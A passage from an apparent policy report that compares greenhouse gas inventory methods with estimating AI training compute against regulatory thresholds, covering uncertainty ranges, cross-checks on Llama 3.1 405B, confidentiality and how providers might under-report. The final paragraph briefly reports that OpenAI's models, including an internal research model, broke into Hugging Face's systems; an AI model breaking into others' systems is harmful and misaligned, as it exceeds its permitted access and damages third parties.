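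An error shared across years affects an estimate of growth less than it affects the totals. Kuenen and colleagues note that an emission factor that is too high in one year will probably be too high in later years. If a default utilisation is 20% too high in both 2025 and 2026, both totals are 20% too high, but the growth rate between them is correct. The errors cancel only if true utilisation stays the same. If it falls because developers spend more time on reinforcement learning, a fixed default will make growth look faster than it was.

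### Epoch AI's confidence classes

For individual models, Epoch AI doesn't calculate a separate range each time. It uses the three confidence classes mentioned earlier, and chooses between them according to how much of the calculation rests on assumptions:

| Class | 90% range | What puts a model there |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | Factor of 3 | The developer published the total, or all the inputs, or all of them except utilisation |
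| Likely | Factor of 10 | Further ambiguity, such as an unknown number format |
| Speculative | Factor of 31 | The estimate rests almost entirely on plausible ranges for unpublished inputs, such as hardware and duration |

A missing utilisation figure alone doesn't lower the class, because Epoch AI's typical range of 30% to 50% is much narrower than a factor of 3.

The classes are too coarse for some estimates. MedBERT's estimate, for example, is uncertain by a factor of 4, which is slightly too much for "confident", so it may belong in a class with a range of a factor of 10. Each model also has a single class for its compute, parameter count and training data size, based on whichever is least certain. A model with a well-documented compute figure could therefore be in a less confident class because nobody knows how much data it used.

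Epoch AI's ranges cover 90% of the probability and inventories' ranges cover 95%, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the errors are log-normal, Epoch AI's factors of 3, 10 and 31 become about 3.7, 16 and 60 at 95%. Converted to 90%, the invented cluster's factor of 2.0 becomes 1.8, well within the factor of 3 that Epoch AI calls "confident". If all four errors moved together, the cluster's factor would be 4.1 at 95% and 3.3 at 90%, slightly outside "confident".

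Kuenen and colleagues grade emission factors similarly, from A to E. An A requires many measurements at many facilities and has a typical error of 10% to 30%. An E is based on assumptions or on a few measurements of a highly variable source, and can be wrong by an order of magnitude. For power stations, the sulphur dioxide factor gets an A and the ammonia factor gets an E. Epoch AI's best class, with an uncertainty of a factor of 3, is closest to Kuenen and colleagues' C, which has errors of 50% to 200%.

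### When the range includes a threshold

As *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out, compute thresholds assume that someone can reliably measure or report training compute. An outsider's estimate can meet that requirement for some models and not for others. For the invented cluster, the answer at a threshold of 10^26 FLOP depends on the assumptions about the errors:

| Assumption | Overall factor | 95% range (10^26 FLOP) | Chance of exceeding 10^26 FLOP |
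|---|---|---|---|
| Four independent errors | 2.0 | 1.05 to 4.4 | 98% |
| Four independent errors and an unknown number format | 2.7 | 0.80 to 5.8 | 93% |
| Four errors with a correlation of 0.5 | 3.1 | 0.70 to 6.6 | 91% |
| Four errors that move together | 4.1 | 0.53 to 8.8 | 86% |

The model probably exceeds the threshold in every row, but the whole range is above it only in the first. An 86% chance may be enough for a regulator to ask the developer for its records, but it would be a weak basis for a fine.

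The same estimate is conclusive for the current European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, because even the lowest figure in the table, 0.53 × 10^26, is more than five times that threshold.

An estimate is inconclusive if it falls between the threshold divided by the overall factor and the threshold multiplied by it. With a factor of 2.0 and a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the inconclusive range is about 0.5 × 10^26 to 2 × 10^26. With a factor of 4.1, it is 0.24 × 10^26 to 4.1 × 10^26. One of Epoch AI's "speculative" estimates would have to exceed 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP to be clearly above the European threshold.

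Estimates just above a threshold deserve extra suspicion because small training runs are much more common than large ones. A regulator who estimates the compute of every model will overestimate more models slightly below the threshold than they underestimate slightly above it. A model estimated at exactly 10^26 FLOP is therefore more likely to be below that level than above it, unless the regulator has already adjusted the estimate for this.

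### Errors outside the range

Both procedures deal mainly with random error, which is as likely to make an estimate too high as too low. Bias pushes every estimate in the same direction. Ezcurra lists eight causes of uncertainty in an inventory, including missing sources, unrepresentative data, misreporting and simplified models. All of them except random sampling error can produce bias.

In one of his exercises, a table of the gas burned by a country's power stations gives 157,041 thousand cubic metres for July, when the figure should be 1,570,410. The missing digit makes the annual total about 8% too low. Neither Approach 1 nor a simulation would reveal the mistake, because both start from the numbers in the table. It becomes obvious only when the compiler compares the gas with the electricity it produced, which implies that the turbines were 363% efficient in July.

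Epoch AI found an error of the same kind in its Nvidia model, which had been using the wrong prices, and a simulation would have repeated that error in all 10,000 runs.

A narrow range can also hide a doubtful assumption. Epoch AI estimated that the cloud company CoreWeave had 781,000 H100-equivalents running at the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 758,000 to 805,000, or about 3% either way. It then checked the figure by multiplying CoreWeave's electrical capacity by the computing power per megawatt at the Stargate site in Abilene. The result, 734,000, was below the range, though it was only 6% lower than the estimate and Epoch AI considered this good agreement.

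The simulation varied Nvidia's sales, the installation delay and the power that newer chips need, but not the assumption that CoreWeave buys roughly the same mix of chips as Nvidia's other customers. The Abilene figure may be the less accurate of the two, since the ratio at one site may not hold for a whole company. Even so, an uncertainty of 3% seems too small for an estimate that takes its mix of chips from other companies' purchases.

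Default factors carry a similar risk. Kuenen and colleagues explain that the range published with an emission factor often reflects only the variation among the original measurements. The true error may be much larger if a compiler applies the factor to another country, a later year or a different kind of plant, and Kuenen and colleagues know of no method to calculate by how much. A default utilisation taken from language models that companies chose to publicise has the same weakness when an estimator applies it to a secretive developer's reinforcement learning.

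Omissions are even harder to account for. Solazzo and colleagues state that their analysis can't assess sources that EDGAR doesn't cover. If the developer in the invented case also trained its model on a second cluster that the outsider didn't know about, the true total could be far above 4.4 × 10^26 FLOP. A range wide enough to allow for every possible omission would be useless. European inventories instead leave omissions, double counting and mistakes of method to expert reviewers, according to Hercule, and the published uncertainty of 5% doesn't include these errors.

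## Checking the estimate against independent evidence

Only a comparison with the amount of electricity generated revealed the missing digit in Ezcurra's table of gas consumption. Such a check works best when the two sets of figures come from different sources. If both depend on the same number, an error in that number changes both, and they still agree.

### Fuel supply against fuel use

Countries calculate their CO2 from fuel twice. The inventory itself usually adds up the fuel that power stations, factories, vehicles and homes burned, which is called the sectoral approach. The reference approach starts from supply and assumes that people burned whatever fuel entered the economy and didn't leave it:

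apparent consumption = production + imports − exports − international bunkers − stock change

The compiler leaves out international bunkers, which are fuel for ships and aircraft on international journeys, and carbon that goes into products such as bitumen. Suppose a country mined 80 million tonnes of coal, imported 30 million, exported 6 million and added 4 million to its stockpiles. Its apparent consumption was 100 million tonnes. If its power stations and factories recorded burning only 90 million, the records of use are probably incomplete.

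A country has to investigate and explain any difference of more than 5%, according to the UNFCCC's course. In one example, supply exceeded recorded use by 21% for both solid and liquid fuels, and the country confirmed that its figures for use left out certain enterprises. In another, the reference approach gave negative emissions for a country that had recorded 98.6% of its crude oil as going into lubricants and wax.

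Real gaps can be much smaller. The UNFCCC's *Report on the simplified review of the national inventory report of Japan* (2025) shows that, for natural gas in 2023, the reference approach gave 5.1% less energy and 5.5% less CO2 than the sectoral approach. The difference was just large enough for an automated check to flag it, and the report says such findings don't necessarily indicate a problem.

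The reference approach can't reveal a wrong emission factor. Compilers use the same calorific values and carbon contents in both calculations, so that any gap between the results reflects a difference in the amount of fuel. A carbon content that is 10% too high raises both results by 10%. The Japanese review therefore includes a separate comparison, which flags emission factors more than two standard deviations from the median for developed countries. A regulator could compare a developer's utilisation with other developers' in the same way.

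Part of this method also applies to chips, since an estimator can compare the number sold with the number that known owners hold. But total chip time would not match the training time of known models, because final training runs probably use only 5% to 17% of a developer's chip time.

### Emissions against concentrations in the air

Scientists can also estimate emissions without fuel statistics, by measuring gases in the air. For example, an aircraft can measure methane upwind and downwind of an oil field. From the extra methane downwind and the wind speed, scientists can estimate how much the field releases per hour.

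*Methodologies*, from the World Meteorological Organization's greenhouse gas information programme IG3IS, describes the more elaborate calculation required for a whole country. Researchers start with a rough map of emissions and use a weather model to calculate the concentrations those emissions would cause. They then adjust the emissions until the calculated concentrations match measurements from the ground, aircraft and satellites.

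This check is only partly independent, because the starting map draws on socioeconomic data, as inventories do. Suppose the starting estimate is 100 tonnes, give or take 20, and the measurements alone give 140, also give or take 20. Weighting each by its precision gives 120. If the measurements were twice as precise, give or take 10, the result would be 132. A dense network of instruments therefore reduces the influence of the starting estimate by making the measurements more precise.

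The measurements also include natural emissions. To separate the sources, researchers may need to measure isotopes or other gases that a source releases at the same time.

### Coal in China and methane in the United States

China's official coal statistics were inconsistent. In *The gigatonne gap in China's carbon dioxide inventories* (2012), Dabo Guan and colleagues calculated the country's 2010 CO2 emissions from two sets of official energy statistics, one national and one provincial. The results differed by 1.4 billion tonnes, about as much as Japan emitted in a year.

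China later revised the national figures. The US Energy Information Administration reported in 2015 that the revision had raised estimates of coal consumption for 2000 to 2013 by as much as 14%, measured by energy content.

The emission factor was wrong too. In *Reduced carbon emission estimates from fossil fuel combustion and cement production in China*, also from 2015, Zhu Liu and colleagues calculated China's fuel use from production and trade, much as in the reference approach. They found that the country had used 10% more energy between 2000 and 2012 than its national statistics showed. They also analysed 602 coal samples from the 100 largest mining areas, and found that the emission factors for Chinese coal were on average 40% lower than the IPCC's defaults. The two errors worked in opposite directions, and the paper's total for 2013 was 14% below those of other prominent inventories.

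Ramón Alvarez and colleagues measured methane emissions at individual US oil and gas facilities and checked the results with aircraft over areas that produced about 30% of the country's gas. In *Assessment of methane emissions from the U.S. oil and gas supply chain* (2018), they estimated that the industry released 13 million tonnes of methane in 2015, give or take 2 million, which was about 60% more than the government's inventory showed. They thought the inventory's methods probably missed emissions from equipment that wasn't working normally.

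In *US oil and gas system emissions from nearly one million aerial site measurements* (2024), Evan Sherwin and colleagues found a larger gap. Across six regions that produced 52% of the country's onshore oil and 29% of its gas, methane emissions averaged 2.95% of gas production, about three times the rate in the national inventory. In 11 of their 15 surveys, fewer than 2% of well sites caused at least half of all well-site emissions. An average based on a few normal sites would miss most of this methane.

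A default utilisation for AI chips could likewise miss unusually inefficient runs, but the estimate would then be too high rather than too low, because those runs perform fewer operations than the default implies.

### Why emission datasets differ

Two estimates can differ without either being wrong. *Differences in anthropogenic greenhouse gas emissions estimates explained* (Lamb, Andrew and colleagues, 2026) reviews why published totals disagree and gives three totals for the world's average annual emissions from 2014 to 2023: 44.4, 54.5 and 56.4 billion tonnes of CO2 equivalent. Each follows the convention of a different group of users, such as those tracking progress under the Paris Agreement.

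The biggest differences come from definitions. National inventories count all the CO2 that trees on "managed" land absorb, including through extra growth caused by rising CO2 levels. Many climate scientists count only the direct effects of activities such as clearing and replanting. This choice changes the estimate of CO2 from land use by about 8.9 billion tonnes a year.

Agreement between estimates can also mislead. Lamb and colleagues point out that many emissions datasets rely on the same few sources of activity data, and that some incorporate others. Two totals may therefore match because their compilers used the same fuel statistics. Anyone comparing two estimates of training compute should likewise check what each one counts and where its inputs came from before treating a gap or a match as evidence.

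### Llama 3.1 405B calculated both ways

For a single model, the main check is to compare the parameter-based estimate with the hardware-based one. Llama 3.1 405B is a good test because Meta published most of the inputs for both. The published figures can replace the 70 days and 40% utilisation assumed in the first worked example.

The parameter formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and Erben and colleagues' more detailed count gives 4.06 × 10^25. Their count may be slightly high, because they assume about 5% of the training used passages of 131,000 tokens. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on the model, the developers lengthened the passages in six stages and reached the full length only in the last.

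Nvidia publishes its own count for this model, 2.17 × 10^16 FLOP for one passage. With passages of 8,192 tokens, that comes to 2.65 × 10^12 FLOP per token, 9% more than the simple formula gives. For 15.6 trillion tokens, the total is 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

Meta's paper also contains a figure of 16.55 trillion tokens, but this is the amount of data that Meta's preliminary experiments suggested for a slightly smaller model, not the amount Meta used. Putting it into the simple formula gives 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP, which is close to the detailed count only by coincidence and does not confirm it.

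For the hardware-based estimate, Meta lists 30.84 million H100-hours in the model's documentation. If all 16,384 chips ran throughout, that was 78 days. Meta's paper gives speeds of 380 to 430 trillion operations per second per chip at different stages of training, or 38% to 43% utilisation. At 400 trillion:

30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4.0 × 10^14 FLOP per second = 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

Some of those hours may not have gone to useful training. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days, and reports only that useful training took up more than 90% of the elapsed time. If 10% of the published hours were lost, the total falls to 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP.

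| Calculation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Parameter formula | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Erben and colleagues' detailed count | 4.06 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Nvidia's operations per token × 15.6 trillion tokens | 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours × Meta's published speed | 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP |
| The same, with 10% of the time lost | 4.0 × 10^25 FLOP |
| Chip-hours × peak speed × default utilisation of 35% | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP |

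The highest result is only 17% above the lowest, but the calculations are less independent than they look. Developers calculate utilisation from the tokens processed and the operations per token, so multiplying it by the peak speed and the chip-hours reproduces the parameter-based estimate. The comparison therefore tests whether Meta's token count is consistent with its chip-hours and processing speed, but it can't test the number of operations per token.

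The Nvidia job whose software used the wrong number of operations per token shows why this matters. A parameter-based estimate using the same number would have agreed with a hardware-based estimate using the reported utilisation, but both would have been about double the true figure.

Using the default utilisation of 35% is a better test because it doesn't depend on Meta's count. The almost exact match is partly luck, though, since the same chip-hours give 3.3 × 10^25 to 5.5 × 10^25 FLOP across Epoch AI's typical utilisation range of 30% to 50%.

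### What a gap between the estimates can hide

Llama's close agreement is not unusual. Erben and colleagues cite earlier research which found that the two methods typically agree, and differ by at most a factor of two even when researchers had to guess some inputs. They suggest that a regulator require both estimates from the provider. They would treat a difference of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance, and the regulator could ask for a detailed justification.

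A ratio between two and ten may have an innocent explanation. The chips may have generated synthetic data, run experiments or repeated work after a failure, none of which appears in a simple count of training tokens. Reinforcement learning can also cause a large gap. For a model like Beam, a parameter-based estimate that covered only pre-training could be several times too low.

But a factor of ten could also allow a serious violation. Suppose a provider declares 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, but its chips could have performed 6 × 10^25 FLOP in the time they ran, six times the threshold. The two figures differ by less than a factor of seven, so the difference would not count as evidence of non-compliance under this rule.

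For a large model, even a factor of two between estimates is a lot of computation. If the parameter-based estimate is 4 × 10^25 FLOP and the hardware-based one is 8 × 10^25, the difference would be enough to train four models at the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

A regulator could require an explanation for a gap above a factor of two, as inventories do for a 5% gap, and treat a gap above a factor of ten as evidence against the provider. But Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing estimates can't detect fraudulent reporting, because the provider supplies the inputs to both. For example, a provider could leave the same phase of training out of its token count and its chip-hours, and the two estimates would still match.

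### Electricity use

Chips use electricity whenever they run, so an outsider can work out a training run's chip-hours from the energy the run used, the type of chip and the power used by the rest of the data centre. Erben and colleagues suggest this as a further check.

Epoch AI has a formula for the power. It multiplies a chip's rated power by 1.82 to include the rest of the server, and then by 1.08 (the value for 2025) to include cooling and other losses. For Llama 3.1 405B, with chips rated at 700 watts:

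30.84 million hours × 0.7 kW × 1.82 × 1.08 = 42 million kWh

An outsider with a meter reading would do this calculation in reverse. Ignoring the electricity used by the rest of the server would make the number of chip-hours 82% too high. Mistaking the type of chip could also make the result wrong by nearly a factor of two, as at Colossus 2.

Even a perfect result would confirm only the chip-hours. The outsider would still need to know the utilisation, and a chip waiting for data also uses power.

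The check is independent only if the energy figure comes from a meter. Meta reports emissions of 8,930 tonnes of CO2 equivalent for training the 405B model, 2,040 for the 70B model and 420 for the 8B model. All three come to about 0.29 kg per chip-hour. Meta evidently calculated the emissions from the chip-hours and the chips' rated power, so working backwards from the emissions only recovers the same chip-hours.

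The AI Act allows the same circularity. Providers have to document a model's energy consumption, but if they don't know it, they may base the figure on the computing resources used. A regulator can't use an energy figure derived this way to check the provider's compute estimate. An electricity company's meter would provide independent evidence, but it normally covers everything at the site, including inference and other customers' work.

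### Benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. An outsider can therefore estimate a model's training compute from its scores. This requires access to the model, but no help from the developer.

Epoch AI collects benchmark scores from many models whose training compute is known. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, then uses the curve to estimate the new model's compute from its score. Combining many benchmarks makes the estimate less dependent on any one. Epoch AI also tests whether the estimate stays reasonable when it leaves out some scores.

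Within one family of models, the relationship between compute and benchmark performance can be very regular. Meta trained small models with up to 10^22 FLOP and used them to predict how well Llama 3.1 405B would do on ARC Challenge, a set of science questions. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the prediction was slightly too low, even though the large model used almost 4,000 times as much compute as the largest small model.

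Inferring compute from a score is harder, especially near the top of the scale. On ARC Challenge, Meta's 70-billion-parameter model scored 92.9% and its 405-billion-parameter model scored 96.1%. Training the larger model took about six times as much compute, so each extra point corresponds to about 1.75 times as much compute, and an error of two points would change the estimate by a factor of three. On MMLU, a broader test of knowledge, the same models scored 79.3% and 85.2%, so each point corresponds to only about 1.36 times as much compute.

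Better training methods cause a more systematic error. If a new model reaches the same score as older ones with a third of the compute, a curve based on the older ones will give three times the true figure. Epoch AI tries to avoid this by using models of similar efficiency, but few are available when the leading developers don't publish their compute.

Developers can also raise a score with very little computation. When Meta ended the training of an 8-billion-parameter model with practice questions for GSM8K, a maths benchmark, the model's score on that benchmark rose by 24%. Doing the same with the 405-billion-parameter model made almost no difference. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a small model was trained with a lot of compute.

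The benchmark check shares no inputs with a developer's claims about a new model, so it is useful for finding false ones. However, it depends on parameter-based and hardware-based estimates for the older models used to fit the curve, so an error common to those estimates would carry over to the check. Erben and colleagues suggest using benchmarks for spot checks on models whose reported compute is clearly below the threshold. The method is too imprecise for models close to the threshold.

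### Supplies of chip components

An estimator can check the number of AI chips in the world by looking at the parts they contain. Each chip needs silicon from an advanced factory, high-bandwidth memory, and special packaging to join the two. Few companies supply these parts. TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker, has roughly 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced silicon.

Epoch AI estimates the supply of silicon by dividing TSMC's revenue by the price of a wafer, the disc from which manufacturers cut chips. In the first quarter of 2025, TSMC earned $4.87 billion from its most advanced process. At $20,000 per wafer, that was about 244,000 wafers, while SemiAnalysis estimated 215,000. In each quarter of 2025, Epoch AI's figure was between 4% and 13% higher than SemiAnalysis's.

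These wafers also go into phones and other products, so they set only an upper limit on the number of AI chips. Packaging gives a tighter limit. Epoch AI's sources put TSMC's capacity for this kind of packaging at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers per month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. If capacity grew steadily, TSMC could package about 645,000 wafers in 2025. Assuming 15 large chips per wafer, that would be enough for 9.7 million chips.

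The computing power sold in 2025, about 13 million H100-equivalents, equals that of 5.3 million B200s. More chips than that were actually sold, because many were less powerful than a B200, though smaller chips also take up less of a wafer. This rough calculation could reveal a sales estimate that was several times too high, but probably not one that was 30% too high.

As with fuel, the estimator has to allow for changes in stocks. Epoch AI cites a report that Nvidia had about 700,000 unsold H200s at the end of 2025, with computing power equal to 3.5% of all that had been sold by then. The suppliers had already shipped the components for these chips, but the chips had not yet appeared in Nvidia's sales.

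Epoch AI's published figures for components don't provide an independent check of its chip count. Epoch starts from its own estimates of chip sales to calculate how much silicon, memory and packaging the chip designers used, so an error in those estimates changes the result in proportion. Supply-side figures are more independent because they come from other companies' accounts and different prices. A real test would have to start from those figures and work forwards to the number of chips.

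### Is there a counterpart to the atmosphere?

CO2 stays in the air long after a factory releases it, and anyone with the right instruments can measure it. Arithmetic operations leave nothing similar to measure later. Most of the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which soon disperses.

Training may leave a trace in the electricity supply. Thousands of chips can stop and start together, for example when they all wait to save a copy of the model. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that this can change a data centre's power use by tens of megawatts almost instantly. A grid operator could detect these swings without the developer's help, and might be able to use them to help distinguish training from inference. But the swings would not show how many operations the chips performed, and a developer could smooth them out with batteries.

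A trained model is more lasting evidence. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone can count them, and if the developer only sells access, outsiders can still test the model on benchmarks. If the developer keeps the model for its own use, outsiders can do neither.

The nearest equivalent to an atmospheric total is the supply of chips, which an estimator can work out from the accounts of Nvidia, TSMC and other suppliers without asking the companies that train models. This supply gives only an upper limit on training compute. The chips in use in 2025 ran for about 8.1 × 10^10 H100-equivalent hours. If all of them had trained models at 35% utilisation, they would have performed about 10^29 operations.

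That ceiling is 10,000 times the European threshold, so an error of 1% in the world total would equal 100 models at the threshold. No plausible measurement of the total could therefore reveal a single hidden model. Methane researchers can follow up a high regional total by flying over individual wells, but flying over a data centre wouldn't show whether its chips are training a model.

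## Reporting, review and concealment

No estimate of the world's training compute is precise enough to reveal one hidden model, so a regulator depends largely on what developers report. National greenhouse gas inventories also rely on self-reporting, by governments. Common tables, a public database of emission factors, review by outside experts, and rules for recalculating past years make the results usable.

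### How countries report and review their inventories

Under the Paris Agreement, countries report their inventories in common reporting tables, which show each category's activity data, its emissions and the emission factor these imply. A reader can therefore compare one country's factor with another's, as the automated check of Japan's inventory did. If a country published only its total, nobody could tell whether an odd result came from the amount of fuel or from the factor.

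A compiler who wants a better emission factor than the default can search the Emission Factor Database, which the IPCC created as a constantly updated library. Researchers can propose new factors, and an editorial board checks whether they are scientifically sound. Compilers remain responsible for choosing a factor that suits their country. The database gets new measurements to compilers sooner than the IPCC's guidelines do, because the guidelines change only after long rounds of review by experts and governments.

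International experts then review each country's report. Under the Paris Agreement, they point out problems and suggest improvements, but the review must be non-punitive and they can't replace a country's figure with their own. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set binding targets for developed countries, was stricter. According to the IPCC, reviewers could adjust a country's estimate if they couldn't agree with it. The adjustment had to be conservative, so that the country's emissions would not be underestimated.

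When an inventory compiler adopts a better method, they need to recalculate earlier years, because the IPCC wants every year to use the same method and data sources as far as possible. The same applies to compute estimates. If the chip-hours used for training grow 2.5 times in a year, but an estimator lowers the default utilisation from 35% to 30% for the second year only, training compute will appear to have grown only 2.1 times.

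Each institution has at least a partial counterpart for training compute:

| Institution | Nearest counterpart | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Common reporting tables | Notifications to the European Commission | Not public, and without separate entries for chips, hours and utilisation |
| Emission Factor Database | Epoch AI's public data; Wang and colleagues' values for 20 kinds of chip | No official status |
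| Expert review | The Commission's powers to request information and evaluate models | A single regulator examines companies, and can fine them |
| Recalculation of past years | Epoch AI's changelog | Covers Epoch AI's own estimates, not figures reported by developers |

Recalculation already works fairly well. Epoch AI revised its past figures after finding an error in its Nvidia prices and double counting of Oracle's chips, and it published both corrections. A factor database would be cheap to set up, but it would contain little about reinforcement learning until developers published measurements.

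### What the AI Act requires

Article 53 of the AI Act, one of two articles that deal with reporting compute, covers general-purpose models whether or not they pass the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. As Erben and colleagues explain, the provider must keep technical documentation that includes the compute, time and energy used for training. It must give the relevant parts to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, on request. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, training compute above 10^23 FLOP and an ability to generate language, or images or video from text, indicate that a model is general-purpose. Providers of open-source models may be exempt from some duties, but not if the model poses systemic risk.

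Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell providers to estimate the model's total training compute before the main pre-training run begins. If the estimate is below the threshold, the provider must keep tracking compute for as long as the model exists, because the guidelines treat the provider's later training as part of the same model. A model like Beam could start below the threshold and pass it months later, during reinforcement learning.

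The notification must give the amount of compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and describe how the provider estimated it. Erben and colleagues recommend also asking for the number and type of chips in each phase, the expected utilisation and number format, the shortest and longest planned duration, and the expected rate of hardware failures. An official could then repeat the hardware-based calculation and spot any number that looked wrong, much as a reviewer can with an inventory table.

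The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If a provider fails to notify, the Commission can itself classify the model. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and doesn't mention training compute as a subject.

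### The permitted error of 30%

The guidelines let providers use any method, as long as they believe the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The European Commission allows this margin partly because providers may have to estimate compute before training is complete. Providers must also document their assumptions and uncertainties.

A report of 2.3 × 10^25 FLOP therefore means the model used somewhere between 1.6 × 10^25 and 3.0 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reported figure is between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, the true figure could be on either side of the 10^25 threshold.

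A provider with good records should be able to meet this standard, since the different calculations for Llama 3.1 405B differed by only 17%, but a provider that has to assume its utilisation might not. In one of the guidelines' examples, a model took 370,000 H100-hours to train. The Commission assumes 50% utilisation and gets 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If the true utilisation were 35%, which is plausible, the total would be about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP, which is 30% below the reported figure and would use up the whole margin.

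### Rules and proposals in the United States

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023, is the closest the United States has come to a federal reporting rule. It set a threshold of 10^26 operations for models and required companies to report the existence and location of any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations per second. That is about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak but half as many at their 8-bit peak, so here too the number format would have affected what had to be reported. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no general federal duty to report training compute appears to have replaced it by December 2026.

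California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most powerful models. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. California's law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting those used in later fine-tuning. A developer has to estimate its compute to find out whether the law applies, but it doesn't have to report the number, so the state receives no figure to check.

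Congress considered several proposals in 2026:

- The FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI, according to Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*.
- A bipartisan House draft from Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports.
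- A Senate draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

Regulators with the power to block unsafe models could use tests of the models to decide which to block. But if the law covers only frontier models and defines them as California does, enforcing it will still depend on estimates of training compute. A federal law that overrode California's and set no compute threshold could make those estimates less important.

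### Confidential figures

Inventory compilers, like anyone estimating training compute, have to deal with trade secrets, particularly in industries dominated by a few companies. Eggleston and colleagues warn that companies may supply worse data if they doubt it will stay confidential. They advise compilers to agree in writing on how much detail to publish, and to combine a company's figure with others if necessary.

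In one example, a country has a single oil refinery and wants to keep its data secret. The compiler combines the refinery's leaks with those from oil exploration, transport and distribution, and includes the emissions from the fuel the refinery burns in a broader category of energy industries. The national total is still correct, but readers can't tell how much came from the refinery.

Merging works for greenhouse gas inventories because their main purpose is to produce a total. A compute threshold, however, applies to each model separately. Suppose three developers train models with 4 × 10^24, 6 × 10^24 and 20 × 10^24 FLOP. The merged total is 3 × 10^25 FLOP, an average of 10^25 per model. From these figures, a regulator couldn't tell that one model is above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP and two are below it.

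Merging figures can also fail to protect the companies. If a regulator published the combined compute of two developers, each could subtract its own figure to find the other's. Eggleston and colleagues tell compilers to avoid groupings that would let someone reconstruct the confidential data. Since outsiders already estimate how many chips the largest AI developers have, a group big enough to hide one of them might have to include most of the industry.

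A British confidentiality agreement from 2013, which Eggleston and colleagues reproduce, offers a better model. The government promised not to pass a company's confidential data to third parties without the company's consent, with a few exceptions. One exception let international reviewers see the data if they had signed agreements not to misuse or share it. Similarly, the AI Act lets the Commission obtain a developer's figures but requires it to protect trade secrets.

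Confidentiality therefore needn't stop the regulator from checking the figures, but it does stop researchers and other governments from doing so. It also keeps measured utilisation out of any public table of default factors. The Commission could publish an average for each type of chip, provided enough developers used that chip to hide the individual values.

### Why a threshold rewards low estimates

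The IPCC's guidelines call for estimates that are neither too high nor too low, as far as anyone can judge. Such estimates suit a government that wants to know its own emissions, but one with a binding target has a reason to report low. This is why adjustments under the Kyoto Protocol had to err on the high side.

A threshold creates a stronger incentive to understate. Understating a country's emissions by 10% only makes them look 10% lower, whereas understating a model's compute by 10% can free its developer from a set of obligations. The developer may be able to do this without lying. For a model with a quarter of Llama 3.1 405B's compute, the different calculations would give between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer could choose one that kept the model below the European threshold and still be within the permitted 30%.

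A provider can also report a figure above the threshold and then contest the classification under Article 52(2) by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk. This is much harder than reporting a figure below the threshold, because the provider bears the burden of proof, the obligations continue while the Commission considers the case, and the guidelines rule out the argument that safeguards have made the model safe.

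A regulator could follow the Kyoto Protocol and use the top of the permitted range whenever a provider can't justify its estimate. A report of 8 × 10^24 FLOP would then count as 1.04 × 10^25. This would give providers close to the threshold a reason to keep better records, but it would also count some models as above the threshold when their actual compute was below it.

### Under-reported and undeclared runs

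Erben and colleagues distinguish two ways to evade the rules. A provider can report too low a compute figure for a model the regulator knows about, or it can leave the run undeclared, so that the regulator has no figure at all.

The inventory method can reveal an under-reported training run if the understatement is large. An outside estimator knows which model to examine and who trained it, and may be able to identify the cluster. But if the outside estimate is uncertain by a factor of 2 and the provider's figure by 30%, the ranges overlap unless the estimate is more than 2.6 times the declared figure. A declaration of 9 × 10^24 FLOP would clearly conflict only with an outside estimate above 2.3 × 10^25. A provider that declared 9 × 10^24 but used 1.5 × 10^25 would probably escape notice.

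If a run is undeclared, an outsider has no model to examine, but the method can still show which companies had enough chips. At 35% utilisation, 10^25 FLOP takes about 8 million H100-hours, or about 920 H100s for a year or 3,700 for three months. A regulator could rule out any company that had access to far fewer. But a developer with 100,000 H100s could finish the run in less than three and a half days. Since final training runs use only a small part of a developer's chip time, those days wouldn't stand out in an annual total.

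An undeclared run may not be illegal, because the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models apply to models placed on the European market. It is disputed how far these duties extend to models that a company uses only internally. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that such models may still be covered. The question arose after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, and OpenAI found that a research model it used only internally had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in. If the Act does cover these models, developers will have to declare some models that outsiders cannot test.

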